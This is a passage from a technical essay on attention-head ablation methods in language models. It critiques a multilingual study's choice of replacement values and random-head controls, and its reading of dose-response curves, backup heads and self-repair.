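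If the averages covered all the text in each prompt, they mixed languages. A prompt for translation into German contains three source sentences and two German ones, so about 40% of its text is German. Suppose the invented head outputs 8 on average in German and 2 in each of the other seven languages. Its mean over prompts for translation into German would be $0.4 \times 8 + 0.6 \times 2 = 4.4$, which is 3.6 below its normal German value. For translation into French, the mean would be about 2.5, only 0.5 above the normal French value. If the average covered all 56 directions, each language would make up an eighth of the text and the mean would be 2.75, which is 5.25 below the German value and 0.75 above the French one. In either case, a head that behaves unusually in one language would seem more important for that language's grammar than it is.

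The averages would also reflect the prompt layout. Translation prompts have language names, colons and worked examples, while a MultiBLiMP item is a plain sentence. Wang and colleagues could match token positions across sentences because their sentences came from templates, but the twentieth token of a translation prompt has no counterpart in a MultiBLiMP item.

Part of this offset would cancel in the grammaticality margin, because both sentences of a minimal pair receive the same replacement. The rest matters only if it changes how later layers choose between the two verb forms. But ablating the POS-10 heads lowered Llama's margin by only 0.092 on average, from 8.64, or about 1%, so a modest distortion could account for much of the drop. The random heads presumably received the same kind of replacement, so comparing against them would correct for some of the distortion. It would not correct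 for all of it if the chosen heads' averages are further from their normal values on grammar sentences than the random heads' averages are.

The opposite error, missing a large effect, is less likely because any constant replacement removes all the number information a head carries, even if the constant comes from the wrong prompts. If German agreement depended heavily on the ablated heads, the German margin should have fallen sharply, unless other heads made up for the loss. The choice of averages therefore casts more doubt on small differences between languages than on the small overall effect.

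Averaging each head's output over the MultiBLiMP sentences of each language would remove most of the doubt. This would take almost no extra compute, since the unablated run on the 2,700 pairs already produces every head output needed.

### In search of a neutral replacement

Even an average over the right prompts can be a value the model never produces. The invented head outputs 9 or 7 in German but never their mean, 8, and later layers may not react to 8 as if the information were missing. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, and spoofing, the effect of misleading information in the replacement. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put the model into a state that never occurred in training.

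Only deletion shows what the head contributed. To reduce spoofing as far as possible, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. They start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

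No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage than $a^*$, the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do less damage. Resampling uses a random value, so its expected damage is an average over many constants, each of which does at least as much damage as $a^*$. Since all these methods delete the same information about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute any damage above the minimum to spoofing.

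They measured this for the heads and feed-forward parts of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. For comparison, they also used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, much as in activation patching.

| Type of ablation | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this type's damage, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
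|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By this account, for the median component, spoofing made up two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Judging by the correlations, mean and resample ablation still rank the components in roughly the same order as counterfactual ablation, while zero ablation often does not.

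These shares may not carry over to grammaticality margins, because Li and Janson count any departure from the model's normal predictions as damage, whereas a margin can rise or fall. They also acknowledge that the best constant may activate a mechanism the model does not normally use for the task, which would make a component look less important than it is.

Optimal ablation still requires choosing a set of prompts. If damage grew with the squared change in the head's output, the best constant would be the mean output over the chosen prompts, which is 8 for the German prompts and 5 for the mixed set. Methods that score heads with adjustable gates, which blend a head's output with a replacement, require the same choice. Combining optimal ablation with random controls also takes a lot of compute, because the best constants depend on which other components are missing, so each random set of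 heads would need its own search.

### When the types of ablation disagree

Wang and colleagues tested their account of the name-completion task by mean-ablating every head except the 26 they had identified. The model retained 87% of its original preference for the correct name. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test on the same heads and model with other reasonable settings, varying the type of ablation, the token positions, and whether they cut whole heads or single connections between components. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

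Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. The score with mean ablation also rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. Simple statistics may explain both results. An average over $n$ independent prompts still contains a trace of those particular prompts, so the expected squared change to a head's output is

$$\Big(1 + \frac{1}{n}\Big)\,\mathrm{Var}(h)$$

With resampling, $n$ is 1 and the change is twice the variance. With seven prompts, about the number Wang and colleagues used per template, the change is 1.14 times the variance. Brinton and colleagues have 100 examples per direction, so this source of error should hardly matter for them.

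Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer whose correct mechanism is known because a compiler wrote its weights from a program. The model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes the positions and the model fails, so the connection seems essential. Resampling replaces the positions with identical ones, so the connection seems irrelevant. Three automatic search methods based on resampling found the mechanism perfectly when the connection was counted as irrelevant, but all three fell short when it was counted as essential. Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation partly defines the task. For name completion, they recommend zero ablation to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation to take that decision as given.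 A similar choice arises with the decision to write German rather than French.

Zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both for Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, lowered the score by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means. On plain arithmetic, the losses were 60.2 and 55.4 points. The standard deviations were between 4 and 10 points, so the two methods are indistinguishable in these results. When a few heads have effects this large, the choice of replacement probably matters less than it does for a change of 1%.

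*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studies heads that emerge when developers train models to reason. In preliminary experiments, mean ablation often failed to separate the groups of heads that the researchers wanted to compare, and they used zero ablation instead. They argue that zero ablation suits their question, which is whether performance suffers when a head's whole contribution is removed. That is reasonable, but clearer separation alone does not show that zero ablation is the better method. As the German-French example shows, zero ablation can separate groups of heads simply because their average outputs differ.

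### Flattening the attention pattern

Another approach leaves the head in place and removes only its ability to select words. Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, make the head's attention weights $A_{ij}$ uniform and leave the value vectors and the output matrix alone. They exempt the first token, on which many heads place a large weight whatever the sentence says. Numbering positions from 0, the new weights at position $i \geq 1$ are

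$$A'_{i0} = A_{i0}, \qquad A'_{ij} = \frac{1 - A_{i0}}{i} \quad \text{for } 1 \le j \le i$$

Suppose a head at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" gives 0.5 of its attention to "The" and 0.4 to "keys". After flattening, "The" keeps its 0.5 and the other four words get 0.125 each. The head still carries some information from "keys", but less than a third as much as before.

This method needs no averaging set, which is useful for research on several languages. In a German sentence, the flattened head averages over the preceding German words, so its output should be closer to its usual German values than a pooled mean or zero would be. But the method only weakens the information rather than deleting it, and a head that already spreads its attention evenly would be almost unchanged, no matter how important it was.

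Sashida and colleagues used flattening to test heads that seem to follow sentence structure. In "He sat on the chair", grammarians link "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on". Some heads attend along one of these links, while others jump directly between "on" and "sat". The researchers ranked the heads of three models by how often they followed each route in English text and flattened the top 10%. They measured accuracy on BLiMP, the English test that MultiBLiMP extends to other languages, and on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy fell by these amounts:

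| Flattened heads | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for the single link | 1.35 points | 4.70 points |
| Top 10% for the direct jump | 4.81 points | 25.17 points |
| Both groups together | 7.11 points | 32.99 points |

Flattening the same number of random heads did less damage in each case. The pattern was similar in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, although in Llama the difference in damage between chosen and random heads was smaller on LAMBADA. Flattening heads chosen for parataxis, a loose attachment of one clause to another, did no more damage than flattening random heads.

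The results show that the selected heads matter, but not that they specialise in grammar. Scores on LAMBADA, which tests the use of wider context, fell far more than scores on BLiMP. Part of that gap arises because a model that guesses still gets half of the BLiMP pairs right but almost none of the LAMBADA words.

Flattening changes where the ablated head attends, and an ablation can also change where later heads attend. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) prevents this second change by first running the model without ablation and recording every head's attention weights. A second run ablates the chosen heads but imposes the recorded weights, so later heads attend to the same words as before and only the content they carry can change. The results were similar to ordinary zero ablation, which suggests that most of the damage in these experiments did not come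 from later heads attending to the wrong words.

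## Which random heads make a fair comparison?

Ablating heads can harm a model even when the heads are picked at random, so researchers compare their chosen heads with random ones. The comparison is simple when the effect is large. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small model to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Ablating four chosen heads in the first layer cut the model's accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while ablating four random heads from the same layer made no difference.

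On grammar in multilingual models, the effects are closer to 1% of the margin. Ablating the chosen heads then does about as much harm as ablating random ones, and the result can depend on which random heads the researchers drew.

### What the random heads have to match

The random set should have as many heads as the chosen set, because removing more heads usually does more harm. It should also come from the same layers. Xu matches the chosen set's number of heads in each layer, because layers differ in how much they contribute to the model's output.

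The copying experiment in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* illustrates how much the layers of the random heads matter. Removing a random head from anywhere in GPT-2 small lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.051 for random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. The five chosen heads averaged 0.412, far above either control. But a set averaging 0.05 would have beaten the first control and not the second.

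The control should exclude the chosen heads, which is difficult when the chosen set is large. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated up to 512 heads of a reasoning model, more than a quarter of the total, and in some late layers most heads belonged to the chosen set. If 60% of a layer's heads were chosen, the control also needed 60%, but only 40% were left, so a third of the control heads had to come from the chosen set. This overlap understates how much the chosen heads differ from random ones.

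Matching on the size of a head's output is less common, but it matters because attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change in a head's output, so heads with large outputs tend to get high scores. Replacing a large output may also disturb the model more, whatever information it carries. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, found that ablating one head in Google's Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much harm as ablating control heads with similarly large activations. When the control heads had output matrices of similar size instead, the ratio fell to 1.2.

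Matching random heads too closely can also hide part of the effect being measured. A head may need a large output to do its job, and comparing it only with other large-output heads then removes that part of its effect. It is safer to report results both with and without matching on output size. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, did something similar for heads that attend to images. They matched random heads first by layer and then also by how much the heads attended to the image, and the effects remained in both comparisons.

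### How many random sets are enough

Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, measured how much random sets differ from one another. The experiment steered heads instead of ablating them, changing where selected heads attended so that an audio model would describe one particular speaker out of six. In Ultravox, steering one chosen set of 29 heads succeeded on 38% of trials. Steering five random sets, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set, gave success rates from 0.8% to 65%. With only one random set, Das could have concluded that the chosen heads were far better or far worse than random, depending on the set. In Qwen2-Audio, five random sets of 34 heads scored between 13.3% and 15.8%, so the spread in one model is a poor guide to the spread in another.

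More test examples do not solve this problem. If $R$ is the number of random sets and $N$ the number of test examples, the variance of the average control effect is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{sets}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{examples}}^2}{N}$$

With one random set, the first term does not shrink as $N$ grows. The usual method for computing a confidence interval resamples the test examples and captures only the second term, so Das gives no confidence interval for the difference between a chosen set and a random control.

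A better method is to draw many random sets and see where the chosen set ranks among them. If $b$ of the $R$ random sets have an effect at least as large as the chosen set, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

This p-value is the probability of ranking at least that high if the chosen set were a random draw. With $R$ random sets, it can't be smaller than $1/(R+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 sets and 0.004 for 250. The limit matters when researchers test several head sets at once. Kadir and Sonntag tested twelve, so they multiplied their smallest p-value by twelve to allow for the extra chances of a lucky result. With 250 random sets, their two best head sets just passed the significance threshold, with a corrected p-value of 0.048. With 20, the corrected value could not have fallen below 0.57, even if the chosen heads had done far more harm than every random set.

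Brinton and colleagues make 16 comparisons for each type of head set, one for each of eight languages in each of two models. By the same rule, they would need about 320 random sets per comparison to have a chance of finding a significant effect in any one language. For one model and one type of head set, that would take about 1.7 million runs on short sentences.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* ablates each of the 144 heads once, records the effects, and builds 1,000 random sets by averaging five recorded effects at a time. This shortcut requires no further runs of the model, but it treats the heads as if they acted separately. Ablating several heads together can do more harm than their separate effects suggest if they normally compensate for one another, so the shortcut is better suited to a first check than a final test.

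### Choosing and testing on different examples

Suppose none of Llama's 1,024 heads had any effect on a task, and every measured effect was noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ten highest scores would still average more than 2.5. Ten random heads would average about zero on the same examples, so the top ten would look special. But the same top ten would also average about zero on new examples.

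For this reason, the copying study chose its five heads on 100 examples and tested them on another 100. The 144 heads ranked in nearly the same order on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On the second 100, the chosen heads had a larger average effect than any of the 1,000 random sets.

But a stable ranking can reflect a real difference in where heads attend without identifying heads that the model depends on more than others. Kadir and Sonntag ranked heads by their attention to the relevant part of an image, and two random halves of their data agreed on 96 to 99 of the top 100 heads. Yet when they ranked heads by attention from the last word of the prompt, each of the four resulting sets had at least one random counterpart that did as much harm or more.

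Brinton and colleagues chose their heads on translation and tested them on grammar, so lucky selection can't explain their grammar results. They do not say whether they tested translation on different sentences from those used to score the heads.

### Translation and exam questions

Ablating the POS-10 heads lowered BLEU on translation about twice as much as ablating ten random heads from the same part of the model. The POS-10 heads therefore clearly matter more for translation than random heads do, but roughly half of the loss came from removing ten heads from that part of the model, whichever heads they were.

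Brinton and colleagues then tested the same heads on GlobalMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many languages, using 400 questions per language. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a randomly chosen wrong answer. Ablating POS-10 lowered this margin more than ablating random heads did. Brinton and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the heads perform a function that other tasks also use.

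The result fits how they found the heads. They scored each head at the colon just before the translation begins, which favours heads that carry content from earlier text to the point where an answer starts. Exam questions also have such a point, but MultiBLiMP sentences don't, and subject-verb agreement may not depend much on these heads.

### The grammar results

For each language, Brinton and colleagues measured how much the grammaticality margin changed after ablating that language's POS-10 heads, its NEG-10 heads, and a random control for each. Negative numbers mean the model's preference for the grammatical sentence weakened.

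| Language | Llama POS-10 | Control | Llama NEG-10 | Control | Aya POS-10 | Control | Aya NEG-10 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | −0.055 | −0.066 | +0.077 | +0.050 | −0.021 | −0.026 | +0.035 | +0.009 |
| German | −0.111 | −0.019 | +0.263 | −0.076 | −0.037 | −0.026 | +0.089 | −0.023 |
| English | −0.025 | −0.095 | +0.050 | −0.002 | −0.009 | −0.006 | +0.023 | 0.000 |
| French | −0.072 | −0.087 | +0.172 | +0.051 | −0.008 | +0.026 | +0.036 | 0.000 |
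| Hebrew | −0.075 | +0.018 | +0.113 | −0.108 | −0.015 | −0.050 | +0.049 | −0.013 |
| Hindi | −0.155 | −0.188 | +0.232 | +0.012 | −0.094 | −0.162 | +0.175 | −0.077 |
| Spanish | −0.105 | −0.093 | +0.224 | −0.069 | −0.017 | −0.031 | +0.056 | −0.015 |
| Turkish | −0.138 | −0.027 | +0.304 | +0.093 | −0.005 | −0.085 | +0.109 | −0.071 |
| **Mean** | −0.092 | −0.069 | +0.179 | −0.006 | −0.026 | −0.045 | +0.072 | −0.024 |

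The average margin before ablation was 8.64 in Llama and 7.08 in Aya, so all the average changes are small. Ablating POS-10 did slightly more harm than ablating random heads in Llama, but less in Aya.

Brinton and colleagues acknowledge that the POS-10 effect is about as large as the effect of ablating random heads. They rely instead on the direction of the effects. Ablating POS-10 lowered the margin in every language and both models, and ablating NEG-10 raised it in every case. They take this consistency as a sign that the model reuses its translation heads for grammar. The body of their paper makes the stronger claim that the top translation heads "strongly mediate" grammatical output, which these numbers do not support.

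For POS-10, the consistent direction means little, because random heads nearly always lowered the margin too. Brinton and colleagues do not count the results this way, but the counts follow directly from their table:

| | POS-10 | NEG-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen heads moved the margin in the expected direction | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Control moved it in that direction | 14 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Chosen heads moved it further in that direction than the control | 7 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

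If a random set of heads lowers the margin in 14 out of 16 tests, a set that is no more harmful would lower it in all 16 about 12% of the time, even if the tests were independent. In the direct comparison, POS-10 did more harm than its control in only 7 of the 16 cases, about as many as expected by chance.

By contrast, ablating the NEG-10 heads, which oppose the correct translation, raised the margin more than ablating random heads did in all 16 cases. In Llama, the increase exceeded the largest increase from any NEG-10 control in six of the eight languages. The evidence that translation heads affect grammar therefore comes mainly from NEG-10.

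If the 16 comparisons were independent, the probability of 16 wins by chance would be 1 in 65,536. But they are far from independent. The same heads lead in nearly all translation directions, so the NEG-10 sets for German and Turkish probably share many heads, and ablating nearly the same heads eight times is closer to one experiment than to eight. If the results for the languages within a model always agreed, there would be only two independent comparisons, and the probability of two wins by chance would be 1 in 4. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these extremes. Brinton and colleagues also report one control value per case with no spread, so readers can't tell how unusual each NEG-10 result is.

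### Influential neighbours

Matching the controls by layer creates another weakness. In Llama, the ten heads with the largest translation-specific effects are all in layers 13 and 14, which have only 64 heads between them. If all the POS-10 and NEG-10 heads for a language were in these two layers, a control for POS-10 would come from the remaining 54 heads, and on average about two of its ten would be NEG-10 heads. Others might rank just below the POS-10 cut-off, so POS-10 would be compared with a control that also contains influential heads.

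This could hide a real effect of POS-10, since removing a control with many heads that narrowly missed selection would do more harm than removing ordinary heads. It could also exaggerate the effect of NEG-10, because its control would contain about two POS-10 heads, and removing those lowers the margin. But two of the ten POS-10 heads should account for only about a fifth of the POS-10 effect, or 0.02 in Llama, which is much smaller than the 0.185 gap between NEG-10 and its control.

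A second control with random heads drawn from all layers would help, as would the upper bound Xu recommends, ablating every head in the layers concerned. If removing all 64 heads in layers 13 and 14 barely changed the grammaticality margin, attention in those layers would matter little for agreement, and ablating any ten heads there could not show much. If the margin collapsed, the similar results for POS-10 and random heads would suggest that agreement depends on many heads in those layers.

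Neither control would show what the NEG-10 heads do, and they may have nothing to do with grammar in particular. Some heads might make a model less confident in general, so removing them would widen the gap between any two continuations. In Llama, ablating NEG-10 raised the margin by 1% to 3.6%, depending on the language, and a slight increase in overall confidence could do the same. To check this, one could measure the gap between two grammatical sentences whose messages differ in likelihood, across many such pairs. If ablating NEG-10 widened those gaps by a similar percentage, the effect would not be specific to grammar.

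### When random heads seem to serve one language

Brinton and colleagues' control results also differ between languages. Ablating random heads instead of POS-10 lowered Llama's margin by 0.188 in Hindi and raised it by 0.018 in Hebrew. This 0.206 gap is wider than the 0.080 gap between the two languages' POS-10 results. From the control values alone, a researcher might think the random heads were specific to Hindi. The Hindi figures come from only 100 minimal pairs, compared with 200 for Hebrew and 400 for the other languages, which may explain part of the difference.

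*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, the study of retrieval heads in which random masking did far more harm in Swahili than in English, provides a much larger example. The researchers hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long Wikipedia text and asked the model a question about that sentence. A head's score is the share of the needle's words that the model produced while the head was attending most strongly to that same word in the needle. Heads with a score of at least 0.01 count as retrieval heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 183 of them across five languages, of which 84 passed the threshold in all five and 22 in only one.

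They then looked for heads involved in moving from one language to another. This time the needle was in English and the answer in, say, German. They credited a head when it attended most strongly to the English word that matched the German word the model was producing. The researchers call these retrieval-transition heads. For English answers, they used Chinese needles. Another language model matched the words. A human annotator checked its matches for Chinese answers and found about two thirds correct, so the scores are fairly noisy.

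To test the heads, they masked them while the model solved mathematical word problems written in a single language. These are the scores for Llama, in percent:

| Heads masked | English, random | English, retrieval | English, transition | Swahili, random | Swahili, retrieval | Swahili, transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| 15 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 21.2 | 28.4 | 48.0 | 19.6 |
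| 25 | 69.2 | 56.0 | 3.6 | 27.2 | 18.8 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 67.2 | 20.8 | 2.8 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Masking 25 transition heads almost eliminated the model's ability to solve the problems, even in English, where it had nothing to translate. No plausible random set would change the conclusion that these heads matter. But they may have a broader role than their name suggests. The researchers examined answers from another model, Qwen2.5-7B, that became wrong both when they masked retrieval heads and when they masked transition heads. On a German exam, 13% of these answers were incoherent with retrieval heads masked and 64% with transition heads masked. Much of the damage from masking transition heads was therefore to general fluency.

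Masking 50 random heads cut the odds of a correct answer by about a quarter in English and by more than four fifths in Swahili, so Swahili's lower starting score does not fully explain its larger loss. If the researchers had selected these 50 heads by some score and left out the control, they could have presented them as Swahili heads.

Masking either 15 or 25 random heads also lowered Llama's Swahili mathematics score by about 20 points, so its Swahili mathematics is probably fragile in general. Masking the top 15 retrieval heads did not lower that score. On an exam in several subjects, however, masking 25 random heads lowered Llama's German score by 8.0 points and its Swahili score by only 0.6, although the Swahili score started at 13.3% and had little room to fall.

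The study does not report how many random sets each figure is based on, and some results look like the luck of a single draw. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking 15 random heads lowered the German exam score by 10.6 points, while masking 25 lowered it by 1.0 and masking 50 by 4.8. The study also does not report that the random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones. The top transition heads are mostly in the middle layers and the top retrieval heads mostly in the last ones, so part of the difference between the chosen and random heads could be a difference between layers.

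The masking may also differ from what the researchers intended. Their formula sets all of a head's raw attention scores to the same large negative number, which they expect to bring its attention close to zero. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so equal scores produce equal attention weights. If the code follows the formula, a masked head still adds an average of the text to the running state, much as in the flattening method of Sashida and colleagues. The researchers masked the random heads the same way, so the comparison with them is still valid.

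To show that a set of heads is specific to a language, researchers need to measure how much more ablating it harms that language than others, and see where this difference ranks among those for several hundred random sets. Brinton and colleagues' grammar results can't be used for this comparison, because they cover the effect of ablating each language's heads only on that language. Ablating the German heads and testing French would provide the missing measurement.

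The copying study made this kind of comparison between two tasks instead of two languages. Its five heads affected copying more than arithmetic by 0.139, while the difference for 90% of the random sets fell between −0.130 and 0.163 (p = 0.078). When the researcher repeated the test with 500 examples, the five heads' difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. The same heads had harmed copying more than any of the 1,000 random sets.

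## How is a curve over the number of ablated heads read?

Brinton and colleagues removed ten heads at a time to get the grammar results above. Ten is arbitrary, and removing five or fifty might have given different results. To check, researchers can repeat the ablation with more and more heads and plot the damage against the number removed. This plot is a dose-response curve, a term from medicine for a graph of a drug's or poison's effect at increasing doses. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed such a "biological gradient" among the signs that an association is causal. His example was the death rate from lung cancer, which rises with the number of cigarettes people smoke per day.

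The curve helps to show how many heads share a function and whether a conclusion depends on the number removed. Hill needed the gradient as evidence of causation because he could not make people smoke, but researchers who ablate heads already intervene on the cause. Unlike cigarettes, heads are not interchangeable. Researchers usually remove the highest-scoring heads first, so each further head should matter less than the one before. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) instead uses "dose" to mean the strength of the ablation of a single component, with zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses.

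### Building the curve

The procedure has three steps:

1. Rank the heads by a score, such as the estimated indirect effect.
2. Ablate the top $k$ heads for growing $k$, say 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and measure the harm each time.
3. At each $k$, ablate many matched random sets of $k$ heads, and plot their average and spread.

With $S_k$ for the top $k$ heads and $R_k$ for a random set of the same size, the quantity of interest in language $A$ is the gap between the two curves:

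$$G_A(k) = H_A(S_k) - \overline{H}_A(R_k)$$

The top twenty heads include the top ten, so the points on a curve are not independent. One very influential head at the top of the ranking can raise every later point.

Matched controls also limit how far the curve can extend. If all the chosen heads came from the 64 in Llama's layers 13 and 14, a matched control that excluded them would run out of heads beyond $k = 32$. If the two sets may overlap, they become more alike as $k$ grows, and at $k = 64$ they are identical, so the gap is zero.

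### Heads that add up and heads that back each other up

Suppose four heads contribute to a task, and removing each one alone does harm of 5, 3, 1 and 1. If the effects add up, the curve rises steeply and then flattens as the heads are removed in that order.

Now suppose two of the four heads back each other up. Removing either one does no harm, because the other does the same job, but removing both does harm of 8. The other two heads still have effects of 1 each. The total is 10 in both cases, but the curves look very different:

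| Heads removed | Adding up, ranked | Adding up, random | Backing up, ranked | Backing up, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the backup case, a ranking by single effects puts the two most important heads last, so the curve stays almost flat until both are ablated and then jumps. Ablating the three top-ranked heads does less than half as much harm as ablating three random heads, because half of all random sets of three contain both backups. A researcher who stopped at three would conclude that the task hardly depends on these heads.

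The difference between the two cases is the interaction between heads $a$ and $b$:

$$I(a,b) = H(\{a,b\}) - H(\{a\}) - H(\{b\})$$

The interaction is 0 for heads whose effects add up and 8 for the pair of backups. It can also be negative, as when one head passes information to another and the task needs both. Removing either head then causes a harm of 8 and removing the other as well adds nothing, so the interaction is −8. This curve is steep and then flat, like the curve for heads with unequal effects. A curve can also flatten because the measure has reached its floor, since accuracy on a test can't fall below zero.

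A straight line means ablating each additional head does about the same harm. If the line coincides with the curve for randomly chosen heads, the ranking has not picked out heads that matter more than others.

Curves can reverse when some heads push the model away from the correct answer. Take six heads with effects of 5, 3, 1, 1, −2 and −4, where a negative number means that removing the head improves performance. Removing them in that order gives total harm of 5, 8, 9, 10, 8 and 4, so the curve starts to fall at the fifth head. Ranking the same heads by the size of their effect, ignoring sign, gives 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 and 4, a zigzag that comes entirely from the ranking. Researchers therefore need to state which ranking they used. Brinton and colleagues use the sign when they choose POS-10 and NEG-10, but ignore it when they list the leading heads for translation.

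### Finding the backups

GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads that contribute more when the three name mover heads from the name-completion task are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways of finding these backups among the model's other 141 heads. When each head was scored by the effect of ablating it alone, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. When each head was scored by how much that effect grew after removing the three name movers, the backup ranked higher 94% of the time.

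This method requires knowing the primary heads in advance. A more general remedy is to rescore the remaining heads after every removal, as in a pruning procedure that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes. But the order of removal matters. In the invented backup case, starting with the heads whose removal does the most harm eliminates the two with effects of 1, and both backups still score zero. Starting with the least important heads eliminates one backup without reducing performance, and the other's score then rises from 0 to 8.

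Pruning aims to make models smaller, so it starts with the least important heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) examined greedy pruning, which removes the heads that matter least at each step, and found that models could lose a large share of their heads without much effect on performance. When heads are removed in this order, the curve should start flat even if the heads' effects simply add together. In the first invented case, it would go through 1, 2, 5 and 10 instead of 5, 8, 9 and 10. This pruning result therefore does not mean that the intact model makes no use of the removable heads.

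Attribution patching can miss backup heads too. Suppose two heads have outputs $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, and performance is $8 \cdot \min(1, a+b)$. Either head alone gives the full score of 8. With both present, the sum is 2, so a slight change in either output doesn't change performance, and both gradients are zero. The estimated effects are then also zero, so neither head would be among the ten with the largest estimated effects.

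### How much of the damage does self-repair hide?

Self-repair is the tendency of later components to make up for an ablated one. Researchers measure it by comparing a component's direct contribution with its ablation effect. The direct contribution is how much the component's own output adds to a word's score through the unembedding step. The ablation effect is how much the score falls when the component is removed and all later components can respond. The two would be equal if nothing later depended on the component, and one would expect the ablation effect to be larger if later components needed its output.

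McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating a layer usually lowered the predicted word's score by less than the layer had directly contributed. They resample-ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player is known for. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the predicted word. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that directly contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

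GPT-2's training used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and earlier researchers suspected that this taught the model to cope with missing heads. This self-repair also occurred in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it.

Do single heads show the same effect? Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested them in several families of models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

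$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the correct word's score rose after the ablation. For some heads with large direct contributions, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relation between the contribution and how much the ablation lowered the score.

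They traced part of the effect to feed-forward neurons that normally cancel some of a head's contribution. If a head adds $x$ and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the net loss is only $0.3x$. A small number of neurons usually did much of the cancelling, but which neurons did so varied by prompt. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten most important for compensating for a given head's removal on more than 16% of the words they examined.

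### Repair by rescaling

Another part of self-repair involves no component taking over any work. Before the unembedding step, a normalization step divides the running state by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the state's size. Removing a head often makes the state smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller too and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

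If a word has a score of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 that removing the head would otherwise take away. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists rather than a precise measurement.

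Rescaling could affect the grammar results. At the first token where the two sentences of a minimal pair differ, the preceding words are the same in both, so the difference in log-probability equals the difference in scores. Rescaling multiplies that difference. If most of the margin arises at that token, a 1% increase in scale would raise the margin by nearly 1%. In Llama, ablating POS-10 lowered the margin by about 1% and ablating NEG-10 raised it by about 2%, so a small change in scale could produce effects of this size.

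The random controls should remove part of this error, but not all if the chosen heads have larger outputs than the random ones. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalization factor at its normal value during the ablation, which would resolve this problem. Brinton and colleagues do not report doing so.

### Cancellation without any ablation

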